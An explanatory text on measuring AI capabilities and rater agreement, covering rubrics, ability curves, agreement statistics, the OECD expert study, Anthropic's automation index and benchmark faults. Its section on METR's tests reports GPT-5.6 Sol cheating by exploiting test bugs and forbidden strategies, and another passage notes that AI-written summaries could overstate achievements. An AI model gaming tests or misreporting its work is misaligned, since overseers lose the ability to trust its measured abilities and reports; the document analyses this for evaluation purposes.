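A checklist would remove most of the doubt about how evidence leads to a level. The OECD could list the aspects of each level, decide in advance how many a system must meet and whether any are essential, and then mark each one as met or unmet. If an expert still chose a different level from the one the checklist gave, it would be clear that they were overriding the result.

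### Estimates where no test exists

Experts judged whether existing tests were relevant to the claims people based on them. Where formal tests were scarce, as they were for social interaction and creativity, the OECD also used competitions, analyses of individual systems and the experts' own estimates.

Experts make these estimates before there is a reading to override, so the estimates don't count as overrides, but they can have the same effect. Suppose level 3 of the office scale also covers negotiating with suppliers, which the test leaves out. An assessor who believes the system is better than its score can estimate that it would negotiate well, and the rule will then produce the higher level. The company should mark which inputs are estimates so that it can compare them with test results later.

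The OECD plans to make this part of its process more systematic. It intends to survey a panel of experts every month about capabilities that public benchmarks do not cover, modeled on a University of Chicago panel of economists. It also wants to identify the levels that lack adequate tests and start developing new tests in 2027.

### Points and pass marks

A rubric score can be reduced to a pass or a fail. *FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which OpenAI published in January, does this for research questions in physics, chemistry and biology. The public set has 60 questions, each meant to resemble a problem that would take a researcher at least three to five hours. The scientist who writes a question also writes a ten-point rubric, with separate items for intermediate steps and the final answer. One chemistry item gives a full point for explaining why the traditional way of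 making a compound allows little control over its structure, and half a point for a vaguer mention of the method's limits. A language model applies the rubric, and an answer with at least seven points passes.

In the first evaluations, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 tied for the best result, succeeding on 25% of the research questions. Models with that success rate can have very different mean scores. A model that gets seven points on a quarter of the questions and none on the rest has a mean of 1.75, while one that gets ten on a quarter and 6.5 on the rest has a mean of about 7.4.

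The choice between points and successes can also reverse a ranking. Suppose system A earns 7 points on every question, while system B earns 10 on half and 6 on the rest.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean points | 7 | 8 |
| Success rate, cutoff at 6 | 100% | 100% |
| Success rate, cutoff at 7 | 100% | 50% |
| Success rate, cutoff at 8 | 0% | 50% |

B has the higher mean, but at the actual cutoff of 7 it succeeds half as often as A. At a cutoff of 8, B is ahead again and A has no successes. Wang and colleagues note that their rubrics would also support using average points or other thresholds. Their instructions to question writers treated 7 to 8 points as a successful solution, so a cutoff of 8 would also have been plausible.

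The more useful figure depends on how the answers will be used. If a scientist will act on them without checking, and a 6-point answer contains a mistake that ruins the experiment, A is the better system. If the scientist will read and repair every answer, B probably saves more work. The company should choose the figure before it sees the scores. Otherwise, an assessor who thinks B looks underrated could switch from successes to mean points, changing the rule for the sake of one system.

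### How ADeLe infers an ability

ADeLe uses a fitted curve. Zhou and colleagues derive a system's ability on one scale, such as knowledge of the natural sciences, as follows:

1. A language model rates every question from 0 to 5 on each of the 18 scales.
2. The system answers the questions, and two language models, one of which also rated the questions in step 1, mark the answers right or wrong.
3. The team sorts the questions by their level on the natural science scale and drops any that are more demanding on another scale. A question at level 2 for natural science and level 5 for logic goes, because a system that fails it may have failed at the logic.
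4. For each level, the team calculates the share of the remaining questions that the system got right.
5. The team fits a logistic curve, which has a falling S shape, to these shares. It adds an artificial point with no successes at level 20, which carries half the total weight and ensures that the curve comes down.
6. The system's ability is the level of demand at which the curve crosses 50%.

For Llama-3.1-405B, step 3 left 3,785 of the 16,108 questions, and the curve crossed 50% at 4.3. The model got 62% of those questions right, but that percentage depends on the mix of questions. Zhou and colleagues calculate that if they repeated the level 5 questions 500 times, the model's accuracy would fall below 40%, but its ability would still be 4.3. The office test's result, by contrast, changes whenever the company adds easy or hard tasks.

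The 50% cutoff is a convention from psychological testing, and it is lower than many readers would expect. A system with an ability of 4 fails about half of the level 4 questions. The curve can be written as

P(*d*) = 1 / (1 + e^(*k*(*d* − *a*)))

where *d* is the demand, *a* is the point where success is 50%, and *k* is how steeply success falls. Suppose *a* is 4.3 and *k* is 1. If the company wants 80% success, as in the office test, it has to go down to a demand of about 2.9. With a steeper curve (*k* = 2) it would be 3.6, and with a flatter one (*k* = 0.5) only 1.5. Three systems with the same ability can therefore differ a great deal in the work one could safely give them, and the company needs the whole curve to see it.

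Zhou and colleagues calculate ability as the area under the curve from zero upwards, which is (1/*k*) ln(1 + e^(*ka*)). For capable systems this is almost identical to the 50% point. With *k* = 1 and *a* = 4.3, for example, the area is 4.31. For weak systems the area is noticeably larger than the 50% point. With the same *k*, a system that would succeed half the time at a demand of zero has a 50% point of 0 but an area of 0.69. The team prefers the area partly because it can never be negative, and a negative ability would make no sense on a scale with a true zero.

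A fitted curve also assumes that success falls as questions get harder. *Measuring Competency, Not Performance* (2025) tested this on medical questions. Success rates fell steadily for most of the 15 weakest language models, including one that dropped from 73.1% on the easiest questions to 2.6% on the hardest, but not for the other four. ADeLe's method would still produce a falling curve for models like these four, because of the artificial point at level 20, and the ability estimated from it would mean little. An assessor should check the success rates from step 4 before relying on the curve.

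The systems' measured abilities also depend on the demand levels in step 1. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) proposes replacing the original rule of thumb for setting question levels with a calculation based on how many people succeed, adjusted to estimate the success rate of the whole world population. If this changed the levels of many questions, the systems' measured abilities would change too, even if their answers stayed the same.

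### Uncertainty near a cutoff

The 100 office tasks are a sample of all the office tasks the company might have chosen, so the system's 78 passes only estimate its long-run success rate. A confidence interval shows how precise that estimate is. A 95% interval comes from a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of repeated samples.

The usual approximation starts with the standard error, which is the square root of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, where *p* is the observed rate and *n* is the number of tasks. For the office system this is √(0.78 × 0.22 / 100), or about 4.1 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of 8.1 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 70% to 86%. The system is still rated level 2 because the rule uses the observed score, but the 80% cutoff is well inside the interval, so the test has not established that the system's true rate is below 80%.

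The level is therefore unstable. If the true rate is exactly 78%, two tests with different sets of 100 tasks would give different levels nearly half the time, even with no change in the system.

Adding tasks narrows the interval, but slowly. With 780 passes out of 1,000, the interval would run from 75.4% to 80.6% and still include the cutoff. The company would need about 1,650 tasks to exclude it at the same success rate. If many tasks are variations on the same expense form, they provide less independent information than the same number of unrelated tasks, and the true interval is wider. The calculation also doesn't account for rater errors, faulty tasks, or a test that leaves out half of office work.

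The company's rule can specify how to handle this uncertainty. It could require the whole interval to be above 80% before calling a system level 3, which requires 87 passes out of 100. That suits a level that gives a system permission to do something, such as handle bookings alone. If level 3 brings extra safeguards, the company might prefer to apply them whenever the interval reaches 80%, which requires only 72 passes. The office system's 78 passes would then trigger the approval step for payments, while its reported level stayed at 2. This classification is precautionary, but the rule is fixed in advance, so it applies equally to the next system that scores 78.

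## How far raters agree

The margin of error around the office system's 78 passes reflects only chance in the choice of tasks. A rater decided each pass or fail, and another rater might have reached a different total. Statisticians have several ways to measure how much raters differ.

### Measures of agreement

Suppose two raters, Ruth and Sam, each mark another system's attempts at the 100 office tasks without seeing the other's marks.

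| | Sam passes | Sam fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth passes | 80 | 10 | 90 |
| Ruth fails | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 85 | 15 | 100 |

Percent agreement is the share of cases to which both raters give the same mark, here 85%. Ruth and Sam would agree on most tasks even if they ignored the system's work, because Ruth passes 90% of tasks and Sam passes 85%. If they assigned marks at random at those rates, they would agree on a pass for 76.5% of tasks (0.90 × 0.85) and on a fail for 1.5% (0.10 × 0.15), which makes 78% agreement by chance.

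Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.85 − 0.78) / (1 − 0.78) ≈ 0.32

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Ruth and Sam's kappa is about one third. Of the 20 tasks that at least one of them failed, they both failed only five, so they would give a developer two very different lists of what to fix.

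The company might not mind the difference, because both totals are above 80 and the system is at level 3 either way. How closely raters need to agree depends on what the company wants to do with the marks.

Kappa also depends heavily on how many tasks the raters pass. Suppose Ruth and Sam mark a weaker system. They both pass 45 tasks, both fail 40, and disagree on the other 15, with one rater passing 10 of them and the other passing 5. They still agree on 85%, but chance agreement is now only 50%, and kappa is 0.70. Under a popular set of labels, 0.32 is "fair" and 0.70 is "substantial", although the raters disagreed equally often in both examples. A kappa from 100 tasks is also imprecise. By a simple approximation, the 95% confidence interval around 0.32 runs from about 0 to 0.64. Publishing the whole table is better than publishing kappa alone.

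Ordinary kappa counts all disagreements equally, which makes little sense for ordered levels. Suppose two pairs of raters each place 100 tasks on a three-level scale and disagree about 20 of them. The first pair's disagreements are all between neighbouring levels, while the second pair's are all between levels 1 and 3. If every rater places 30 tasks at level 1, 40 at level 2 and 30 at level 3, ordinary kappa is 0.70 for both pairs.

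Weighted kappa gives larger gaps more weight. It is 1 minus the ratio of the observed weighted disagreement to the weighted disagreement expected by chance. The weight is usually the square of the gap, and in this example chance would produce an average squared gap of 1.2. The first pair's average is 0.2, which gives a weighted kappa of 0.83, and the second pair's is 0.8, which gives 0.33. Squaring treats a gap of two levels as four times as bad as a gap of one, and nothing in an ordinal scale justifies that exact figure.

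Krippendorff's alpha uses the same idea, 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement, but it works for any number of raters, even if some of them skipped cases. It has versions for categories, ordered levels and numerical scores. For Ruth and Sam's original table, it is also 0.32.

The intraclass correlation is for numerical scores, such as points on a ten-point rubric. It asks what share of the variation in scores comes from real differences between the cases:

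ICC = case variance / (case variance + rater variance + leftover variance)

Suppose Sam always scores answers one point lower than Ruth. They rank the answers in the same order, and a version of the formula that leaves out rater variance gives 1. The full formula gives 0.89 if the variance between answers is 4. The difference between the two versions matters when there is a cutoff. On OpenAI's research questions, an answer that gets 7 from Ruth and 6 from Sam passes or fails depending on who marked it.

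| Statistic | Suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | A first look at any set of categories | Looks high when nearly everything passes |
| Cohen's kappa | Two raters and unordered categories, such as pass and fail | Drops when one category dominates |
| Weighted kappa | Two raters and ordered levels | Depends on the weights |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Several raters, missing ratings, most kinds of data | Also drops when one category dominates |
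| Intraclass correlation | Numerical scores from two or more raters | Drops when the cases are all alike |

### Strict and lenient raters

Of the 15 tasks they disagreed on, Ruth passed 10 and Sam passed 5. Sam may be a little stricter, but the difference could also be luck.

A rater's severity distorts the scores more when raters mark different cases. The first office system passed all 20 tasks on appointments but only 8 of 20 on expense claims. If Ruth marked the appointments and Sam marked the claims, the company cannot tell whether the system is worse at expense claims or Sam is a stricter rater.

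A many-facet Rasch model separates the two. For pass-or-fail marks, it assumes that

ln(*P* / (1 − *P*)) = ability − difficulty − severity

where *P* is the chance that this rater passes this system on this task. The model estimates all three quantities together from the whole set of marks. Suppose a system has an ability of 1.5 and a task has a difficulty of 0. A lenient rater with a severity of −0.5 would pass the attempt 88% of the time, and a strict one with a severity of 0.5 would pass it 73% of the time. Once the model has estimated the gap, the company can work out what the system would have scored with a rater of average severity. For ordered levels, the model adds a term for how hard it is to move from each level to the next.

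Raters have to mark some of the same tasks before their strictness can be compared. If Ruth marks only appointments and Sam marks only claims, no calculation can separate the rater's strictness from the difficulty of the work. Each could mark a few of the other's tasks, or both could mark a shared set.

The model also assumes that a strict rater is equally strict with every system. A rater who is lenient only with one developer's systems will fit the model poorly, but adjusting for their average severity will not correct their marks. Severity is also measured relative to the other raters, so if everyone who marks the office test is too generous, they will all appear normal.

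### The OECD's study of 2021

In 2021 the OECD asked 11 computer scientists whether AI at the time could answer the questions in its Survey of Adult Skills, a test of everyday reading and mathematics for people aged 16 to 65. Their ratings are now out of date, but the study is unusually informative about expert raters because the OECD published how far they agreed on each question and what they said when they met.

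According to the OECD's *Methodology for assessing AI capabilities using the Survey of Adult Skills (PIAAC)*, the experts had a week with the test materials and then two weeks to complete an online survey. For each of 57 literacy and 56 numeracy questions, they chose 0% (AI cannot do it), 25%, 50% (maybe), 75%, 100% (AI can do it) or "don't know". They had to assume that a research team would spend up to a year and $1 million adapting existing techniques to the test, with one system for all the literacy questions and another for all the numeracy questions. Ten days later they discussed the results online for four hours, after which they could change their answers. The numeracy ratings were badly split, so the OECD recruited four specialists in mathematical reasoning, who rated only the numeracy questions in September 2022.

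The next table combines results from the OECD's *Experts' assessments of AI capabilities in literacy and numeracy*. The majorities exclude "maybe" and "don't know" answers.

| | Literacy | Numeracy |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 11 | 15 |
| Questions | 57 | 56 |
| Questions with a simple majority | 54 | 53 |
| Questions with a two-thirds majority | 48 | 18 |
| The same, with 25% and 75% counting for less | 30 | 3 |
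| Ratings of "maybe" or "don't know" | 20% | 12% |

A simple majority is very easy to reach, since a group misses it only by splitting evenly, so the two-thirds figures are more informative. If every expert with a definite answer had tossed a coin instead, about 21 of the 57 literacy questions and about 15 of the 56 numeracy questions would still have reached two-thirds agreement. The experts reached it on 48 literacy questions, far more than by chance, but on only 18 numeracy questions, barely more than by chance.

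Most of the numeracy experts were individually quite consistent in their answers, but they leaned in opposite directions. Five gave AI an average of 0 to 20%, and four gave it 80 to 100%. In literacy, even the most pessimistic expert's average was 46% when the OECD counted the answers as yes or no. Although the experts disagreed more about numeracy, they chose "maybe" or "don't know" less often there than in literacy, so their apparent confidence was a misleading guide to which ratings to trust.

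The majority result shows none of this. By simple majority, the raters judged that AI could answer 67% of the easiest numeracy questions, 75% of those at level 2, 63% at level 3 and 40% of the hardest. Few of the raters thought AI was moderately good at numeracy, though readers might infer from these figures that most did. The OECD itself warned that thin majorities had decided the results.

#### One general system or many narrow ones

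The discussion showed that the experts had interpreted the rating task differently. One numeracy question shows a salesperson's logbook and asks how much she should be paid back for her last trip. The answer is the miles travelled times a rate, plus a daily allowance. Some experts rated AI highly on this question because they reasoned that a system could be trained to answer it, given enough similar tables. Others gave low ratings because they had in mind a single system that would also have to handle the test's maps, graphs and pictures, and they doubted that anyone could build it with the time and money allowed.

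In numeracy, some experts rated one system for the whole domain, as the instructions asked, while others treated each question as a separate problem. The two groups could have given different ratings even if they agreed on every fact about the technology. The same ambiguity affected literacy but caused less disagreement, probably because most literacy questions were closer to what language systems already did. The numeracy questions came in more formats, so the difference between a narrow system and a general one was larger.

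The pessimists and the optimists were rating different constructs, so an average of their ratings measures neither. Using a many-facet Rasch model would have been a mistake, because it would have treated the pessimists as severe and the optimists as lenient, and adjusted everyone towards the middle. It would have been more useful to ask each expert separately about a system trained for this one problem and a system for the whole test.

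#### Why the specialists changed little

The OECD tried to clear up the ambiguity before the four specialists rated the numeracy test. It gave them a fuller description of the skills tested and nine sample questions, and asked them to describe a system that could handle the whole test. The specialists found the instructions clear, and the variety of questions did not bother them.

Their ratings still ranged from very negative to mostly positive, with two in between, even though all four made much the same forecast. This time the problem was the year allowed for preparation. AI for mathematics had advanced quickly since the first round, and three of the specialists thought that a team starting now would succeed within the year. The fourth rated what existing techniques could do, although he agreed that AI would probably get there within a year.

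The group ratings therefore changed little. The specialists' majority ratings were 12 percentage points lower than the original group's at level 2 and somewhat higher at the other levels. The OECD concludes that neither the new instructions nor the new expertise made much difference to group ratings, but the comparison can't establish that because the people, the instructions and the state of AI all changed at once. A change in the technology could have hidden a large effect of the instructions, and one or two votes can decide a majority among four people. The OECD's suggested fix, a shorter preparation period, does address the cause the specialists described.

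### Language models as raters

A language model can apply a rubric to thousands of cases for much less than experts would cost, and it does not get tired. People usually judge its marks by how well they match human marks, so the choice of human baseline matters.

ADeLe relies on GPT-4o to rate all its demand levels. To check the model's ratings, Zhou and colleagues drew 50 questions for each of the 18 rubrics, 900 in all, and made sure that every level had at least three questions. Five of the paper's authors rated the questions, with three people rating each one, at first independently. If the highest and lowest ratings for a question were two or more levels apart, they discussed it until they agreed. Otherwise they took the majority rating. The team then compared GPT-4o's ratings with the consensus.

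They measured agreement with an index called *r*WG:

*r*WG = 1 − (variance of the ratings / variance of ratings spread evenly over the scale)

Zhou and colleagues treat agreement above 0.7 as good. Before the discussion, the human raters averaged 0.83, with a low of 0.70 for knowledge of the social sciences and a high of 0.91 on several rubrics. GPT-4o averaged 0.86 against the consensus, ranging from 0.75 for applied sciences to 0.94 for natural sciences and verbal expression. The GPT-4o figures are described as Spearman correlations, which measure how similarly two raters rank cases, in one passage of the preprint, but as *r*WG in its methods section and in the *Nature* supplement.

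An average *r*WG of 0.86 is much weaker than 86% agreement. On a scale from 0 to 5, evenly spread ratings have a variance of about 2.92. Two ratings one level apart have a variance of 0.5, so the usual formula gives an *r*WG of 1 − 0.5/2.92, or 0.83. A model that was one level off the consensus on every question would therefore score 0.83. An average of 0.86 could come from a model that matched the consensus on fewer than one question in five and was one level off on the rest, or from a model with many exact matches and a few large misses.

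The index also tends to overstate agreement, because its chance baseline assumes that raters use all six levels equally often, which real raters seldom do. Two people who picked at random among levels 2, 3 and 4 would average 0.77, well above the threshold. Zhou and colleagues reduced this problem by including some questions from every level. A weighted kappa, or Krippendorff's alpha for the three-person ratings, would have addressed it more directly.

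The two averages also do not show that GPT-4o is a better rater than a person. The human average compares three people who rated alone, while the model's average compares it with a consensus from which the raters had already removed many of their individual mistakes. A fair test would compare one person's first ratings with a consensus of other people, then do the same for the model. Zhou and colleagues also refined the rubrics while trying them out on both human and AI raters. This is a sensible way to write clear rubrics, but the human raters helped write them and may have tested them on the same model, so the agreement between them and the model is weak evidence of how people who had no part in writing the rubrics would apply them.

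Other models can apply the rubrics too. In the supplement, average agreement with the same consensus was 0.83 for DeepSeek-V3 and 0.74 for Llama-3.1-8B, a far smaller model. Llama's worst result was 0.54, for knowledge of the formal sciences. The averages correspond to typical gaps of about 0.9 levels for GPT-4o, 1.0 for DeepSeek-V3 and 1.2 for Llama, in a calculation that gives large misses more weight than small ones.

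Zhou and colleagues say that the levels have no ground truth and that people are not the gold standard for them. They propose also checking whether the levels predict how AI systems perform. DeepSeek-V3's levels predicted success on the questions about as well as GPT-4o's, and the small Llama's did moderately worse. Predicting performance is stronger evidence than matching five colleagues' ratings, because whether a system answers correctly does not depend on how anyone reads the demand rubric.

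People may also be unable to check a model's ratings. The same team had GPT-4o look for questions whose official answers were wrong. A researcher with a background in computer science then reviewed 50 of the answers that GPT-4o had rated as surely inaccurate. The reviewer agreed with 32% of these verdicts, disagreed with 6% and was uncertain about 62%. For ambiguity, which takes less specialist knowledge to judge, the reviewer was uncertain about only 8% and disagreed with 22%. The disagreement rates alone would make GPT-4o look better at spotting wrong answers than at spotting ambiguity, but the reviewer could not tell whether most of its verdicts on wrong answers were right.

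### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

In September 2026 Anthropic published an estimate of how much of its own AI research and development Claude does. Its R&D Automation Index uses a scale from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the scale runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, where AI works without any human involvement. At AL3, AI collaborates and may do large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

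In August, Anthropic put 26% of its AI research and development at AL4, up from less than 1% in February. It put over 90% at AL3 or above and found no work at AL5. Anthropic's own models made the ratings from internal records, including Slack messages.

The headline figure depends on the line between AL3 and AL4. Suppose Claude does all the work from an engineer's one-line request, but the engineer steps in twice to change its approach. This could be AL4 because Claude worked from a high-level prompt, or AL3 because two interventions might count as close direction. Two careful people could easily disagree, and so could a person and a model.

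Small errors at the line between AL3 and AL4 would matter because so much of the work is close to it. If 90% of the work is truly at AL3 or AL4, and the model labels a tenth of AL3 work as AL4 but never underrates anything, a true AL4 share of 19% would produce a reading of 26%. The February reading of 1% limits how bad the model's judgement can be, since a rater that called everything AL4 would have reported far more. It does not rule out errors at the boundary, because if much less of the work was at AL3 in February, there was less for the model to overrate.

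Using a second Claude model to check the first would help only with random slips. Models from one developer are likely to share training data and methods, so both might give credit for plausible work that a person later had to redo. Their agreement would be high, but the error would stay in the index. If Claude wrote some of the summaries in the records, any that overstated what it achieved would mislead every rater who relied on them. Human raters would also be misled if a supervisor gave directions in a meeting and nobody wrote them down.

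Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledged the lack of standard methods and the risk of using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work. Neither that article nor Mint's gives a figure for how closely the models' ratings match people's. Until there is one, the rise from February is more believable than the exact share in August.

A convincing check would not take much work. Anthropic could draw a few hundred records, with extra ones near the line between AL3 and AL4, and have two people rate each without seeing the model's rating. It could then publish the full table of human and model ratings. For some of the records, the raters should also ask the engineers involved what happened, to catch errors that come from the records themselves. Outsiders may be able to run this check. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives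 over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several organisations access comparable to its employees'.

Human raters at the company would not be fully independent either. In February 2026 Anthropic had to judge whether its model Opus 4.6 could easily automate the jobs of its entry-level researchers. METR, a group that tests how well AI systems work on their own, notes in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that most of the relevant tests had become too easy for the model. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. People can make the same errors, just as two models can, when they work with the same model in the same offices and their employer has a stake in the answer.

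### Which remedies help

The best remedy depends on why the raters disagree. ADeLe's raters gave several reasons when they met. Some had misunderstood a term, mostly those who did not use English every day. Some did not know enough about a subject to judge how hard a question was, or came from a culture where different things count as everyday knowledge. A few could not explain their ratings, and Zhou and colleagues suspect they were tired, since rating 50 questions on a single rubric took 30 to 60 minutes.

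Anchors and sample questions help with misunderstandings, but only about the parts of the instructions they illustrate. Zhou and colleagues found their anchors useful, and the OECD's specialists were clear about what the numeracy test required after seeing nine sample questions. But those specialists still gave very different ratings, because the sample questions couldn't show how to treat a year of future progress.

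Casabianca and colleagues recommend training raters, and the office company could do this with 20 tasks whose marks it has already settled. But training can raise agreement without making the marks more accurate. If the trainer teaches Ruth and Sam to fail every expense claim with a receipt in the wrong folder, their kappa will rise whether or not the folder matters. A convention like that belongs in the rubric, where critics can find it and raters who join later will follow it.

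#### Agreement before and after discussion

Agreement between raters is stronger evidence that they are right if they haven't discussed the scores with each other. Suppose each of three raters is right 80% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated. The majority is then right about 90% of the time, and when all three agree, they are right about 98% of the time. If the second and third raters simply copy the first, all three always agree, but they are still right only 80% of the time.

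The Delphi method is meant to keep the benefits of discussion without this problem. Experts rate separately and anonymously, see a summary of the group's ratings, and rate again, repeating this until they reach consensus or the organiser stops. Anonymity makes it harder for a senior or forceful person to sway the others. But each expert still sees the group's average, so those who move towards it in the second round may have been persuaded by a better argument or may just not want to stand out.

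The OECD study and ADeLe both borrowed from Delphi, with opposite results. Each of the OECD's 11 experts received their own ratings alongside the group's average and could revise them after the meeting, but none did. Neither conformity nor new information changed their ratings, which makes sense if they disagreed about what the question meant. ADeLe's raters reached a consensus each time because their procedure required them to discuss every large gap until they agreed. This produced a usable set of levels, and probably a more accurate one where someone had misread a word. But the consensus is not evidence that the rubric is easy to apply, so the relevant figure is the 0.83 from before the raters' meeting.

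The OECD's first ratings were not completely independent either, because the experts shared a mailing list during the survey and several used it to exchange questions and comments. The OECD reasonably wanted this exchange, since perhaps only one or two experts knew of a system that could do a particular task. An organiser can share such knowledge and still keep the ratings independent by circulating facts before anyone rates and holding back opinions until everyone has. If Ruth knows that a calendar program has a fault that affects three of the tasks, Sam should hear about the fault but not her marks.

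Many testing programmes settle disagreements by adjudication, in which a third rater decides the cases that divided the first two. For Ruth and Sam, that means 15 tasks. This takes little extra work and keeps a level from depending on which of them did the marking. However, the adjudicator never sees the 80 tasks that both of them passed. If expense claims that look complete but contain the wrong amounts have fooled both Ruth and Sam, those passes will stand. The company should therefore add a random sample of the agreed tasks to the adjudicator's pile, without saying which they are. If the adjudicator fails 4 of 20 agreed passes, around 16 of the 80 may be undeserved, which is more than the 15 disagreements.

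## When a departure from the score is justified

An assessor may think the resulting level is wrong even when raters agree on every mark. Some reasons for thinking so justify reporting a different level, but most call for some other response.

| Ground for departing | What it usually calls for |
|---|---|
| Broken items | A correction, applied to every system |
| Leaked test data | A new test |
| Rule-breaking by the system | The scoring rule fixed beforehand, then a new test without the loopholes |
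| Weak elicitation (the setup failed to draw out the ability) | A new test, and a revised rubric if the old one left the setup open |
| Evidence outside the rubric | An override if the fact is rare and decisive, a revised rubric if it keeps coming up |
| An expert's general impression | A small weighted adjustment at most, and preferably a new test |

### Broken items and leaked answers

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from real software projects. A model reads a description of a bug and changes the code, and it passes if the new code satisfies hidden tests. OpenAI published the set in 2024 after experts screened the problems, and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts.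 At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked every flaw they flagged.

OpenAI's audit found serious faults in 82 of the 138 problems it covered (59.4%). In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests accepted only one way of writing the solution; one, for example, required a function name that the description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description had not asked for, and the remaining 5.1% had other faults. The 59.4% rate can't be applied to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI selected problems that a good model often failed, and broken problems are over-represented among those. The audit still shows that at least 16.4% of the full set is faulty.

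Faults like these justify correcting the score, but the size of the correction depends on which problems a model passed. A model that passes 400 of the 500 problems scores 80%. If it failed all 82 faulty problems, removing them raises its score to 400 out of 418, or 96%. If it passed 31 of them, its corrected score is 369 out of 418, or 88%. The second case is realistic, since GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. The audit also left out the problems that o3 solved reliably, which is where one would expect to find tests that accept wrong code.

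GPT-5.2 may have solved some of the 31 because it had seen the answers. In one case the tests required a parameter that the description did not explicitly ask for, and the model's written reasoning mentioned the software release that had introduced it. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models (GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview) about every problem, with up to 15 turns to vary its approach. Each model could reproduce the original fix or specific wording from the description for some problems. The Gemini model did this for one problem given only its ID.

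Removing the leaked problems and rescoring would be a correction, but assessors can rarely do it well. A model may have learned from a leaked answer even if it cannot recite it. Different models have also seen different problems, so removing only the ones each model recites would give each model a different test. Nobody knows how many points a leak adds, so an assessor who takes five points off for leakage is overriding the score with a guess.

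OpenAI recommended a new test, SWE-bench Pro, where the same kind of probing revealed fewer and less serious leaks. New tests also become less useful over time. The best score on the public part of SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI has since audited that benchmark too.

Faulty tests lower scores on SWE-bench Verified and leaked answers raise them, so a single adjusted figure would have concealed two opposing effects. The leaks help most on faulty tests, because they supply details that the task description leaves out. Anyone claiming that a model scoring 80% was "really" at 90% would have had to know which effect was larger. OpenAI had an interest in explaining away its models' failures, so the 59.4% figure calls for some caution. Its evidence of leaks is easier to believe, because it casts doubt on the successes of OpenAI's own models.

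### Rule-breaking by the system

METR measures the length of tasks that AI models can complete, where length is the time a skilled person would need. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and detected more cheating than it had in any other public model with the same agent setup. METR defines cheating as improving the result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. METR got three very different horizons depending on how it scored the attempts that involved cheating.

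| Cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

Suppose a system taking the office test passes 60 tasks honestly, fails 20 honestly and breaks the rules on the other 20. Its score is 60% if the company counts rule-breaking as failure, 75% if it leaves those tasks out, and 80%, enough for level 3, if it counts them as passes. As an estimate of what the system could do honestly, 60% is right only if it would have failed all 20 of those tasks, 80% only if it would have passed them all, and 75% only if it would have done as well on them as on the rest. The 75% is too high if the system broke the rules mainly when the work was hard. When METR left out cheating attempts, it had no data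 on several of its most informative long tasks.

Counting rule-breaking as failure is easy to defend if the score is meant to measure doing the work as instructed. It was also METR's rule before it tested this model, so the score is 11.3 hours, and choosing 71 hours would have been an override. The 71-hour figure provides very little information, even though it looks like a sensible compromise between the other two, because its interval extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

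METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement, and any one of them alone would have misled readers about the model's rank. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that 11.3 hours puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, while 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks. A single figure would also have left out the cheating, which an employer would want to know about regardless of the model's time horizon.

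METR still judged, from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend in AI, that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks. It reported this separately from the time horizons, so a reader can accept the measurements without accepting the judgement. The judgement warrants some caution because OpenAI supplied the benchmark scores, and because a trend is weak evidence that any one model follows it. OpenAI also had to approve the text, although METR writes that the review concerned confidential material and did not alter its conclusions.

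The best remedy is to close the loopholes and rerun the affected tasks under the same rule. METR believes the wording of prompts and tasks affects how often a model cheats, so clearer instructions might lead to fewer doubtful attempts.

### Weak elicitation

A low score can also reflect the harness, the software that presents tasks to a model and carries out its actions. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the score surprised the company because the same model had solved a longstanding open problem in mathematics and beaten a Pokémon game.

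OpenAI found that the official harness threw away the model's private reasoning after each move, so the model had to work out the game again every time. The harness also deleted the oldest messages when the record of a game grew too long. After OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the deletions with summaries, the model's score on the public set of games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

An assessor who suspected weak elicitation before this experiment would have been right, but could not have known how far to raise the score without the new test. The assessor might have guessed from the model's success in mathematics that it played about as well as a person. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games, so a score raised to that level would have been too high even for the improved harness.

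Two months later ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, tested OpenAI's next flagship model under two harnesses. According to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model selects, while the Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning and compresses long conversations. Each row below gives the results for one reasoning-effort setting.

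| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
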